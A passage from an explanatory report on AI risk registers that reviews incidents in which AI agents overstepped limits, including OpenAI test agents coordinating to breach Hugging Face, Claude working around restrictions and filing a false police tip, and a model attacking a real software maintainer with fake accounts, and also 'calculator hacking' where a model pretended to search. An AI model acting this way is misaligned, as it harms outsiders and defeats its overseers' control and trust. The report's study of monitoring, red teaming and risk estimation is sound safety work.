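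Some of the danger was visible in the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. The agents rarely gave up, even when a task looked impossible. A risk register could have listed tests with no safe way to stop, with an owner and a simple safeguard, without anyone having to predict a break-in at another company.

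The agents' cooperation is the best candidate for a risk nobody had imagined. OpenAI trains some models to work in teams, and it believes that agents carried this habit over to tasks they were meant to do alone. They shared discoveries, divided the work and influenced one another's decisions. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO". OpenAI had listed models that escape, but its published categories did not describe agents from separate tests joining in one attack.

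The breach caused far less harm than OpenAI's minimum for a severe risk. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data or products, and nothing in its account suggests deaths or losses near $1 billion. OpenAI still called the breach a "warning shot". A register that records only severe harms would omit an event like this, although it may be the best available evidence about a severe version of the same event.

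### Unintended actions on real systems

In October 2026, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, each reported cases of Anthropic's models acting on real systems that were not supposed to be targets.

*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude took unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, during Anthropic's own tests and internal use. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

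In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam. Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable".

The institute's case also dates from July. During a test with internet access on and cyber safeguards off, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), it reports that it replayed the scenario and told the model the target was a real, unrelated person, but the model did not attack less often.

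Anthropic's February 2026 policy already listed sabotage by a misaligned model, so the company had named the kind of risk that both cases belong to. But a policy about catastrophic sabotage gives staff little reason to think about a false murder tip. It is hard to imagine anyone writing that entry in advance, and equally hard to estimate the harm. The harm was trivial because a spam filter caught the tip, but a detective who believed it could have wasted weeks or questioned an innocent person.

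It is also unclear who should own the risk from the institute's test. Anthropic made the model, the institute ran the test, and a volunteer or company outside both could have suffered the damage. Anthropic and the institute could each reasonably expect the other to have the risk in its register. Whoever runs a test should record the risk to outsiders, because they control the internet connection.

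### Comparing the five cases

| Incident | On a published list? | Harm estimated beforehand? | Anyone watching? | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's sycophancy, April 2025 | Yes, in the Model Spec but not the framework | No published estimate | No specific test; some testers were uneasy | Users complained |
| Emotional reliance and delusion, from 2024 | Reliance yes, in a system card but not the framework | No; estimates of frequency came in October 2025 | Reliance was not in the standard tests until then | Early testing, then users, families and lawsuits |
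| Breach of Hugging Face, July 2026 | Yes, in both OpenAI frameworks | No published estimate | Monitors were not running on these tests | Hugging Face's security team, then an alert at OpenAI |
| Claude's actions on real websites, reported October 2026 | Yes, but only as a broad category | No published estimate | Not closely enough to catch the police tip quickly | Anthropic reported them |
| Claude's attack during a UK government test, July 2026 | Yes, but only as a broad category | No published estimate | The test ran with cyber safeguards off | The institute reported it |

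Each of the five incidents came from a kind of risk that was on at least one list. This is some evidence that a lack of imagination isn't developers' main problem. But the specific events, especially the agents' message board and the false police tip, were more surprising than their categories, so a lack of imagination still explains part of what went wrong.

The other causes need different remedies. OpenAI had named sycophancy and emotional reliance as risks but had not measured them, a gap it could fix with better tests and user studies. In the Hugging Face case, it had suitable monitors but had not switched them on for the relevant tests. Spending more time thinking up new risks would not have prevented either failure.

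The severity bar played a part in all five, since none of the events was close to a catastrophe when developers first noticed it. A high bar is reasonable for deciding which risks deserve the most expensive safeguards, but it works poorly for deciding what to record, because a small event can show that a large one is possible. Emotional reliance is a different case, because the total harm could be large even though each conversation affects one person.

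The estimates column varies least, because no published document gave a range for the harm from any of these events before it happened. The companies may have had internal figures, and OpenAI says it estimates severity and probability for loss of control. An auditor with access should ask for that estimate as it stood before July 2026 and compare it with what happened.

### Hindsight

Hindsight makes it easy to overstate how well the lists predicted incidents. Once people know that a model broke into another company, they can find a sentence in an old framework that seems to predict it. A category such as "loss of control" is broad enough to fit almost any case of a model doing something it shouldn't.

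A fairer test is what somebody could have written the day before the incident. In June 2026, OpenAI's staff could have written "a model under test escapes its isolated environment and reaches an outside company", because the framework already described most of that. They would have been much less likely to write that agents from separate tests would organise themselves through a software service. One of the outside investigators found the attack surprising despite years of warnings about such events, judging by Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

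The warning signs have the same problem. The note of 12 May was one line in a huge volume of activity at the time, though it looks important now. The response to the late May observations is harder to excuse, because a team recognised that agents had reached the internet without permission. OpenAI says some early signs should have led to a faster response.

OpenAI's claim about its monitors also benefits from hindsight. The company says its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. But by August OpenAI knew what the attack looked like and, while investigating it, had improved its monitors' ability to spot this type of behaviour. The system it had in early July might have done worse. A test of the August version on an incident its designers had never seen would be more convincing.

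Advice written before an event is better evidence than a reconstruction written afterwards. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute used public evidence it had collected by 3 June to recommend that OpenAI evaluate the risks of internal use before using models broadly inside the company. It identified internal models as a weak point, though it did not predict the breach.

### The choice of cases

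Five well-known incidents are a biased sample. People learn about an incident when someone outside the developer notices it or when the developer discloses it. An unimagined harm may go unrecognised for years, as the damage to the ozone layer did, and would not appear in a table like the one above. The sample also omits listed risks that developers caught early, so it makes monitoring look worse than it is.

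Even the best-documented case has a gap in its outside review. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. They produced a 91-page analysis, but the missed signs in May and the slow response after 16 July fall outside those dates, so the public depends mainly on OpenAI's own account of both.

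The three cases from July 2026 are also closely alike. In each, a capable model with a route to the internet went beyond what the people running it intended, so the cases should count as closer to one lesson than three. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) mentions another such case, in which OpenAI paused an unreleased model after it escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Constellation Research's *OpenAI*, an article about the company's August pause, lists headlines about 19 attempted attacks that the UK institute had found and about Claude hacking three companies.

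Five cases are too few to show that unlisted kinds of risk are rare. If a share *p* of all incidents came from kinds of risk that nobody had listed, the chance of seeing none in a random sample of five would be (1 − *p*)⁵. This stays above 5% until *p* reaches about 45%, so the table is compatible with almost half of all incidents coming from unlisted kinds of risk. Since the sample isn't random, the true share could be even higher.

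The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. An auditor could also compare each of these with the list in force on the day it happened, ideally without telling the person doing the matching how it turned out. If none of the 44 fell outside the lists, the same calculation would lower the upper limit to about 7%. That figure would apply only to misbehaving agents. METR's collection would provide little evidence about slow harms such as emotional reliance, which rarely take the form of an incident with a clear date.

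## Finding risks that are not on the list

Comparing a register with past incidents reveals missing risks only after something has gone wrong. People who keep a register can also look for missing risks in advance by questioning colleagues, analysing how a system's parts interact, or observing what models do.

The choice of method depends on what kind of risk is missing. Interviews can recover a risk that somebody knows about but never reported. A risk that nobody has imagined can only be found by analysis or by observing a model's behaviour.

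| Procedure | When to use it | What it mostly finds |
|---|---|---|
| Kim's twelve questions | Any time | Risks that somebody already knew about |
| System-Theoretic Process Analysis | During design and after each change | New combinations of familiar parts |
| Probabilistic risk assessment | Before release | New routes to known kinds of harm |
| Open-ended red teaming | Once there is a model to test | Some behaviour nobody expected |
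| Grouping real conversations | After release | New schemes, mostly of known kinds |
| Replaying real conversations | Just before release | Unexpected behaviour, if it is common enough |
| Automated exploration | Before release | Known kinds of misbehaviour in new situations |
| Incident and near-miss reports | All the time | Both kinds of missing risk, but only after a first event |

### Kim's twelve questions

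Kim pairs each of three reasons why a risk is missing from a list with each of four ways in which knowledge gets separated from the people who need it. A risk may be visible only in one place, at one time, under one condition, or at one scale. Kim took these four separations from TRIZ, a method for solving engineering problems.

Kim gives three sample questions, such as "What can be a risk neglected by people?", and leaves the user to write the rest. The table gives suggested wording for all twelve questions, using the example of a company that is about to let an AI agent do office work.

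| | Ignored: somebody noticed, but nobody acted | Inaccessible: somebody knows, but the searchers can't reach the knowledge | Unavailable: nobody knows yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space | What does one team put up with that other teams have never heard of? | What do suppliers or other customers know about this agent? | Where will the agent work that nobody has tried? |
| Time | Which old warning did people drop? | What did staff who have since left know? | What will change with the next model update? |
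| Condition | Which problem do people excuse because it happens only in busy weeks? | Which unusual conditions has only the supplier tested? | Which conditions has nobody tested? |
| Parts and whole | Which small faults could add up? | Which systems will the agent deal with whose rules the company can't see? | What might several agents do together that none does alone? |

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent simple enough to practise on. Whenever a user edits a calendar, the agent checks for clashes, moves meetings and emails the people affected. Its three tools list events with all their details, change an event, and send an email. Here is how three of the twelve questions might be answered for this agent.

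The searchers start with "ignored" and "space" and ask the company's executive assistants what they put up with in other people's calendars. One says that managers write private things in event titles, so the assistants have learned to write "a conflict came up" when they move a meeting. Nobody has told the AI agent to do this. The searchers add "the agent reveals a private appointment to colleagues" to the register, based on an answer from somebody who had never thought of it as an AI risk.

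For "inaccessible" and "parts and whole", the searchers ask which outside systems the agent will interact with. A large client also uses a scheduling agent, and only the client's supplier knows that agent's rules. The two agents might keep moving the same meeting, emailing everyone each time. The searchers can ask the supplier about the rules, or run the two agents together on a test calendar.

Combining "unavailable" with "time" produces a dated task to search again when the underlying model changes. The supplier plans to replace the model in the spring, and interviews can't fill the gap because nobody has seen how the new one handles a clash.

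Kim suggests using the risks already on the list as starting points, and repeating the exercise regularly because some risks become visible only later. A team that wants to be thorough can also ask each of the twelve questions separately about events and consequences, and about occurrence and impact, which makes 48 combinations. For most teams, the twelve questions and a meeting with people from several departments are probably enough to start with.

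Kim's scheme gives a more detailed reading of the three disasters mentioned earlier:

- Before Hurricane Katrina, people had not worked out what would happen if a Category 3 storm coincided with badly designed levees and a failure of the flood-control system.
- Before the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, managers in "a rush to completion" made poor decisions despite several signs of danger. Kim treats the spill as a technical risk combined with a managerial one.
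- Before the Fukushima accident, people ignored warnings. The earthquake and tsunami then combined with technical weaknesses, poor planning and communication, and cultural problems.

Kim places none of the three in the "unavailable" column, but classified them in hindsight and left testing the method on real projects to future research, so this is only weak evidence that the questions work. Investigations also tend to produce this result, because after a disaster people look hard for anyone who saw it coming, but nobody collects the equally worrying memos from projects that turned out fine.

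Browning offers a larger grid of 36 places to look, which crosses six parts of a project with six conditions that make surprises likely, such as complexity, rapid change and a culture that punishes bad news. One reader objected that this only heightens awareness and doesn't detect anything. Browning replied that people could have known about many surprises if they had examined the right things earlier.

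Neither grid can identify risks that nobody knows of, but organisations also often fail to use what their own staff know. Before the Hugging Face breach, one OpenAI team had already seen the agents' messages. Asking other teams what they had noticed but not pursued would have been an easy way to find out what staff knew.

### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

Safety engineers in aviation, rail and the car industry use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find accidents that can happen even when every part works as designed. It may therefore reveal a risk that no individual employee knows about. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, describes four stages:

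1. List the losses people want to avoid, and the hazards (states of the system that could lead to them).
2. Draw a map of who or what controls what, with commands going one way and feedback the other.
3. For each command, ask whether a hazard could follow if nobody gives it, if somebody gives it wrongly, if it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or if it lasts too long or stops too soon.
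4. Work out why each of these unsafe actions might happen.

Doshi and colleagues adapt this method to the calendar agent and trace one hazard to a safeguard. A user adds an event called "STD treatment appointment", which clashes with a work meeting. The agent offers to move the meeting, and the user agrees. The agent then emails the user's colleagues and discloses details of the appointment. There is no attacker, and all three tools work correctly.

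The analysts begin with the people affected, in this case the user and the others invited to the meeting. They write down what each person values and restate it as a loss. The user values privacy, so one loss is a leak of private information. The others value timely notice, so another loss is a late update.

Next, the analysts ask what the agent could do to cause each loss. It could cause the privacy loss by including private information in an email, so they require emails to leave out private reasons for a change unless the user explicitly authorises including them.

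A model might still misread a requirement written in ordinary language, so Doshi and colleagues make it more exact. They specify that event details are private from anyone not attending, that anything the agent works out from those details is at least as private, and that no email may contain data that is private from its recipient. Software outside the agent checks each email against these rules before it is sent and blocks any that break them. If it is unclear whether something is private, the software prompts the user to clarify.

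Asking the four stage 3 questions about the "send email" command adds more entries. If the agent sends nothing, a colleague turns up to an empty room. If it sends the email before the calendar change goes through, the colleague may get the wrong time. An agent that keeps sending updates would be a nuisance, though duration hardly applies to a single email.

Doshi and colleagues tested their rules on a formal model of the system, using a program that checks every sequence of steps up to a set length. Without the rules, the program quickly found sequences that leaked private data. With them, it found none, and the agent could still reschedule meetings. This is good evidence that the rules are consistent and block the hazard in the model. In a real agent, the rules would also depend on correct labels, since a private event marked "public" would pass the check.

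The best published figure for how much work the analysis takes comes from a Google pilot on the reliability of its services, which Mylius reports. Two engineers worked on it part-time for five months and identified several defects. Google estimated that finding these defects at the start "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". Google made this estimate about its own pilot, with hindsight, but preventing even one such incident might justify that much work.

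Mylius found that developers' safety frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but no systematic method for identifying hazards. One method older than System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is the hazard and operability study, in which engineers apply guide words such as "no", "more" and "less" to each part of a process. Ziosi and colleagues warn that methods designed for systems with clear boundaries and predictable behaviour can be hard to apply to frontier AI.

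STPA can miss a loss that nobody lists in the first stage. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) notes that engineers have traditionally used it where people agree on what is unsafe, such as an aeroplane crash. People disagree about whether heavy reliance on a chatbot, for example, is unsafe, so the analysts should include people with different views of the harm.

The map in the second stage can also be incomplete. Before the Hugging Face breach, an analyst might have drawn the shared software service as a tool that each agent used separately. The map would then have had no line between the agents, and nobody would have asked what information might pass between them. Analysts can look for such missing lines by checking, for every shared file, service or log, whether one agent can write something there that another can read.

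Language models can do some of this work because STPA divides it into small steps that a person can check. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to such a tool and identifies new hazards, including unlogged model calls and reports released with unresolved errors. A team using a model for this should therefore log each call and have a person approve the result.

### Probabilistic risk assessment

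In probabilistic risk assessment, analysts trace the sequences of events that could lead to an accident and estimate how likely and how severe each one is. Engineers have used it for spacecraft and nuclear plants, which they can divide into parts with known failure rates. A neural network has no such parts, so *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) starts from aspects of the system, including its capabilities, specialist knowledge and affordances (what its surroundings let it do).

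Assessors go through a list of these aspects and sketch how each could lead to harm in society. They work both forwards from an aspect and backwards from a harm. For the calendar agent, working forwards from "can email anyone" leads fairly quickly to the privacy leak. Working backwards from "a competitor learns a company secret" might lead to a risk the team had missed, such as an email telling a supplier that a meeting has moved because of merger talks.

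They then put the likelihood and severity of each scenario into broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, and record their evidence and assumptions. Wisakanto and colleagues provide a workbook for this.

Each band in a register needs a note of the cases or model behind it. A band that covers one order of magnitude just meets the ten-to-one limit for a "known" estimate, even if the assessor chose it with almost no evidence. Otherwise, a team could fill in the whole workbook and move every risk out of the unknown-impact cells without learning anything.

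The search also depends on the list of aspects and harms. Ziosi and colleagues report a warning from earlier research that such taxonomies take a long time to develop and can seem complete when they are not. Assessors are likely to find new routes to listed harms, but much less likely to find harms the list omits.

### Open-ended red teaming

Red teamers can find risks that no diagram includes, because they work with the model itself. SaferAI's scoring of developers, described earlier, draws on a fuller proposal, *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025). The framework recommends doing most risk modelling before the final training run and leaving open-ended red teaming for the training and pre-release period, when there is a model to explore.

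Under this proposal, the developer's own staff and outside organisations both explore the model systematically, with the expertise, time and access that SaferAI looks for in its scoring. The developer doesn't restrict either group to listed categories, and promises not to interfere with or suppress the outsiders' findings.

The findings go through several rounds of triage, each more thorough than the last. Early on, the team may draw a fishbone diagram, which arranges the possible causes of an event along branches. If a finding turns out to be new and severe, the developer analyses it further and revises the risk model.

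Campos and colleagues give the example of a model that can read very long texts. Suppose a developer assumes in its risk model that an AI system can help with biological weapons only if it learned the relevant facts in training. Red teamers then discover that the system can also learn them from documents a user pastes into the conversation. The harm is the same, but the developer has to add a new step to the risk model and assess the risk again. For example, removing dangerous papers from the training data would no longer be enough.

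Open-ended testing has found behaviour that surprised developers, such as GPT-4o imitating a user's voice. But inviting people to suggest risks doesn't guarantee new ideas. For example, many entries in OpenAI's Preparedness Challenge were about persuasion.

The testers may also examine too small a part of the system. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) argues that red teaming has narrowed from a broad exercise in critical thinking to a hunt for flaws in individual models. It recommends teams with mixed expertise that also examine how models, users and their surroundings interact. For the calendar agent, such a team might include an executive assistant and a privacy lawyer as well as someone skilled at tricking chatbots.

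An unsuccessful search is hard to interpret. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that failing to elicit an ability doesn't prove the model lacks it, and they expect testers usually to elicit less than a model can do. The register's record of each search should therefore also show who took part, how much time they had and what access they were given.

### Grouping real conversations

After release, users try far more things than any red team could. Anthropic built a system called Clio to find patterns in their conversations without choosing the categories in advance. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

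1. A language model summarises each conversation, for instance by its topic, and leaves out private details.
2. Software groups conversations with similar summaries.
3. A model reads samples from each group and gives the group a title and a description.
4. The system arranges thousands of groups into a hierarchy.
5. An analyst browses the hierarchy and marks anything odd for closer review.

In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. Processing 100,000 conversations cost an estimated $48.81, or about a twentieth of a cent each, excluding staff time to review the results.

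Anthropic used Clio to find abuse that was not visible in any single conversation. In one case, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules individually, but the accounts belonged to a coordinated spam network, and Anthropic removed them. Another group of accounts used the same complex prompt for sexually explicit role-play. Clio's results also led Anthropic to accounts that were reselling access to Claude.

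Anthropic also uses Clio to look for unknown unknowns at uncertain times, as it did in October 2024 after releasing a model that could operate a computer, and in the months before that year's US elections. Most of the election-related activity that Anthropic removed was ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which its rules already banned. In these published cases, Clio uncovered new schemes and users who had gone unnoticed, but the kinds of misuse were already known.

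Clio is poor at finding rare events because it looks for patterns across many conversations. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that it could miss a single case of extreme misuse. It also can't show what people do after they close the chat.

To keep people from being identified, Clio ordinarily discards small groups of chats, which makes unlisted risks harder to find. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper about extracting private information from Clio's output, gives fewer than 50 chats as an example of the cut-off. For safety investigations, Anthropic removes this limit and lets a small number of authorised staff trace results to individual accounts. An auditor should ask which version the company ran, because the ordinary version may have discarded the most unusual groups before anyone saw them.

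OpenAI has used AI judges to look for conversations in which the user's mood gets worse, and then to try to work out whether the model did something wrong (Sheahan, 2026, *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*). These conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain a breach of OpenAI's Model Spec.

In one of them, a user made an ambiguous request for a spreadsheet macro to delete certain data. The model wrote code that deleted entire rows, and the user lost everything. Most of the published examples broke rules that OpenAI had already written. In a more borderline case, the model ended almost every message with the same offer, for eight turns in a row, which would be harmless once but became annoying when repeated.

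More capable judges did better, with GPT-5 ahead of OpenAI's older o3 and o1 models. But a search that starts from unhappy users will probably miss harms that users enjoy. Many people liked being flattered by GPT-4o, at least at first, so looking for drops in users' mood would have been a poor way to find its sycophancy.

### Replaying conversations with a new model

A developer can also search for unlisted risks before release by using real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes one method. The researchers take conversations that users had with an earlier OpenAI model, remove identifying details, cut each one off after a user message, and have the new model write the next reply. An automated audit searches the replies for misbehaviour that nobody has listed, and graders estimate how often each known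 type occurs. After release, the researchers compare their estimates with how often each type occurred.

One advantage of simulated conversations is that the new model is less likely to notice the test. When Williams and colleagues asked a model to tell tests from real use, it labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from traditional tests as tests, but only about 5% of real conversations. It labelled simulated conversations as tests at a rate much closer to the rate for real ones.

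The clearest success concerns "calculator hacking", a behavior that appeared with GPT-5.1, in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues found that their audit would have revealed this before release. It is a good example of an unimagined risk because few people would have listed it, but it is fairly harmless.

The evidence is still thin, partly because the researchers already knew about calculator hacking when they ran that audit. For GPT-5.4, they predicted in advance that no new misbehaviour would reach about 0.003% of ChatGPT conversations, and an audit after release found none. This agrees with the prediction, but it also means the method had no new misbehaviour to find. They underestimated GPT-5.4's rate of calculator hacking by a factor of 21, predicting 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations when the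 actual rate was 35.2. They attribute most of that error to differences between the simulation and real use.

The sample size limits which failures an audit can find. By the same calculation as for the five incidents, a failure that happens in 0.003% of conversations has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 conversations. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of including it, and a 95% chance would require about 30 million. If the failure did appear, the audit would still have to notice it.

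Replaying old conversations may also fail to test abilities that only the new model has. If nobody could use the previous model to run a company's payroll, its conversations won't show how the new model handles that task.

Outsiders can do a weaker version of this search. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Their estimates for three recent models were within a factor of about three of the real rates on average, and calculator hacking appeared at a rate similar to that in real use. But errors were about 37 times larger for the kinds of misbehaviour most relevant to agents than for the rest. An outside auditor could use this method for a chatbot but should not rely on it for an agent.

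### Automated exploration with Petri

If a developer has no suitable real conversations, it can have a model simulate some. In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, a free tool for this. A researcher writes a short instruction describing a situation to explore. An auditor model plays the user and simulates the tools, while the model under test responds over several turns. A third model, the judge, scores the transcript for misbehaviour.

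In Petri's first release, Anthropic used 111 such instructions on 14 frontier models and elicited deception, help with misuse and attempts to undermine oversight, among other things. *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and new measures to stop models from noticing that they are being tested. For version 3, Anthropic built an add-on that runs tests with a model's real instructions and surrounding software, and handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

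Petri can explore many more situations than people could test by hand, but somebody still has to decide what to explore. *ANCHOR* (2026) describes it as a way to test researchers' hypotheses about misbehaviour. An auditor model may find behaviour outside those hypotheses, but a judge looking for deception could easily give that behaviour a low score. Petri is therefore better at finding new situations in which a known problem occurs than at finding new problems.

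*Audit tools of the trade* (2026) found that an auditor model's success in eliciting misbehaviour can also depend on the resources it is given, such as a codebase. The experiment covered three behaviours chosen in advance, including sycophancy. Anyone who reports that Petri found no misbehaviour should also say what resources the auditor had.

Researchers are trying to make the invented situations more realistic. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), the auditor starts from a real transcript and continues it for several turns. This combines the realism of replayed conversations with some of the open-ended exploration Petri allows.

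Petri's transcripts are more useful than its overall scores for finding unlisted risks. Sheahan and Carroll ranked 11 models by how often they misbehaved in ordinary WildChat conversations, and their ranking agreed with Petri's on 53 of the 55 pairs of models. This could be because everyday failures predict serious ones, or because Petri's overall scores largely reflect everyday failures, such as made-up facts. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which explanation is right. The transcripts most worth reading are those that were hardest for the judge to classify, because an average score hides them.

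### Incidents and near misses

Incident reports can reveal a risk that nobody had imagined, because people can report an incident without first having a category for it. Public collections include the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Ziosi and colleagues caution that many such databases rely on voluntary reports, so they may contain the most publicized events rather than the most likely or most serious ones. A register keeper can use these databases for ideas but shouldn't use them to estimate how common a risk is.

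A developer's own incidents are more informative. OpenAI paused internal use of a model designed for long tasks after several incidents, then built new tests from the failures it had seen. It found that improving the model's results on these tests led to safer behaviour in real use.

Near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but didn't, are cheaper to learn from. They are also easy to ignore, since nobody outside complains. A basic procedure has four steps:

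1. Tell staff what to report, with examples, and include anything a model did that surprised them.
2. Give them a quick way to report it that bypasses their own manager if necessary.
3. For each report, ask what stopped the harm and what would have happened without it.
4. Check whether the register already has that event. If not, add it, even if nobody can estimate the impact.

The false murder tip that Claude submitted to the Philadelphia police shows why the third step matters, because it might have done harm if it had not been marked as spam. The new entry would be "an agent makes a false report to a public authority", which is broader than the original event and much more useful.

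People have to feel safe reporting risks. Browning recommends rewarding whoever brings bad news, and asks students which of two similar projects is riskier, one with 100 identified risks or one with none. Browning says many executives wrongly choose the first. If managers treat a growing register as a sign of failure, staff will soon learn to leave risks off it.

A company that has used STPA can investigate a near miss faster. Mylius describes a companion method, Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory (CAST), which investigators have applied to the Boeing 737 Max crashes and the Fukushima accident. CAST uses the same kind of map as STPA, so the team can start by marking where the real event departed from the map it already has.

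OpenAI had such an opportunity when its agents crashed the shared software service a few days before the breach. If staff had treated the crash as a near miss as well as an outage, they would have asked what the agents were using the service for. They might then have added the missing line between the agents and the service to the map before the agents reached Hugging Face.

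## Estimating harm when its size is unknown

A search for missing risks often produces entries with a clear description and an empty impact field. If staff fill the field with a single number so that they can rank the entry, their choice of number can put the risk almost anywhere in the ranking.

Suppose a named event has a 2% chance of happening in a year and would kill between 10 and 10,000 people. Multiplying gives an expected 0.2 to 200 deaths a year. If another entry has a firm expectation of 5 deaths a year, the first risk could deserve a twenty-fifth of the attention or forty times as much. Choosing the middle of the range doesn't help, because there are several middles:

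| Figure chosen for the harm | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom of the range | 10 | 0.2 |
| Geometric midpoint (the same multiple from each end) | 316 | 6.3 |
| Average, if each tenfold step is equally likely | 1,446 | 29 |
| Arithmetic midpoint | 5,005 | 100 |
| Top of the range | 10,000 | 200 |

It is better to record the range, along with the harm at which the ranking would change. Here that is 250 deaths, because 2% of 250 is 5. Staff who can't say how many people would die may still be able to say whether the average is likely to exceed 250. The average can be far from the typical case. If 19 events in 20 killed 10 people and the twentieth killed 10,000, the average would be about 510, enough to outrank the other entry.

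A very wide range gives managers little guidance, and one that the estimators have narrowed to look tidy gives false precision. The entry should therefore also state how sure the estimators are that the true harm falls within the range, such as 90%.

### Splitting the harm into parts

People who can't estimate the total harm from an event can often estimate parts of it. Four questions cover most cases: how many people or systems the event would reach, how badly it would affect each one, how long it would last, and how much of the damage could be undone. Reversibility sometimes needs its own field in the register, because some harms, such as deaths, are permanent, while a bank can refund stolen money.

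Estimates of cybercrime show how much this can help. Cybercrime Magazine's *Cybercrime Statistics Worldwide* (2026) repeats a prediction of $10.5 trillion in damage for 2025, a single figure that its publisher has been compounding from $3 trillion in 2015. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) instead builds a total from victim surveys and security spending figures. The summary from their research institute, GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs*, gives about $200 billion a year in losses to individuals, $200 billion in costs to businesses and $100 billion in extra spending on defence. The total is $500 billion, with a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion.

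That interval just meets the ten-to-one limit for a "known" impact. Its weakest point is probably that it scales up a British survey of businesses and an American survey of individuals to the whole world. It also leaves out stolen intellectual property and damage to reputations, which the $10.5 trillion figure includes. But critics can inspect and replace each part of the estimate, whereas they can only question the growth rate and starting point of the compounded figure.

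Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, split the harm from AI misuse in a similar way. For each type of attack, they multiply three quantities:

expected yearly harm = number of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

They calculate this with and without AI and add up the differences for all types of attack. They then multiply the total by a factor for how the developer releases the model, which is 1 for public API access, lower for restricted access, and possibly higher if anyone can download the model.

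In Anterola and colleagues' central estimate, a developer would have to cut effective access to about 1.5% of the public level to keep the extra cyber harm below $1 billion a year. This implies that public access would cause about $67 billion in extra harm a year. They chose the inputs as illustrations, so this figure isn't a forecast. They use the 1.5% as a target for auditors, who could test whether a developer's identity checks and monitoring reduce access that much. For biological weapons, they concluded that there was too little evidence to support a number and listed what was missing. A register keeper can likewise fill in the parts that have evidence and leave the others blank.

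Splitting can also make an estimate look better founded than it is, because errors multiply. If three parts each have a ten-to-one range, multiplying all the low ends and all the high ends gives a range of a thousand to one. If the parts vary independently, all three are unlikely to be at the same extreme. Independent 90% ranges can be combined by squaring the logarithm of each high-to-low ratio, adding the squares and taking the square root, which gives the logarithm of the combined ratio. If the uncertainty is roughly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, three ten-to-one ranges give about 54 to one. But a more capable model might both reach more victims and harm each one more, in which case the true range is closer to a thousand to one.

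### Asking experts

Where records are insufficient, estimates of harm depend on judgement. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a procedure meant to reduce overconfidence. Experts make their estimates alone, discuss them as a group, and then revise them individually before an organiser combines the results. For each quantity, an expert gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies within that range.

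Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied it to AI-assisted cyberattacks. Their model has four inputs:

- the number of attackers;
- the number of attempts each attacker makes in a year;
- the chance that an attempt succeeds;
- the damage in dollars from each success.

Researchers built nine attack scenarios and first used past incidents and expert review to estimate the inputs for attackers without useful AI. The next step was to estimate how each input would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve particular hacking tasks. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they approached agreed to do this for one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small company. Each expert had to make about 50 estimates.

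A program then picked an expert at random, drew a value for each input from that expert's ranges, and multiplied the values. It repeated this many times, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation, to produce a distribution of yearly damage that preserves the disagreement between experts.

The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the hacking tasks got harder. Quantities may have produced more disagreement partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while damage has no upper limit. Even so, the results suggest that the impact column of a register needs more expert time than the probability column.

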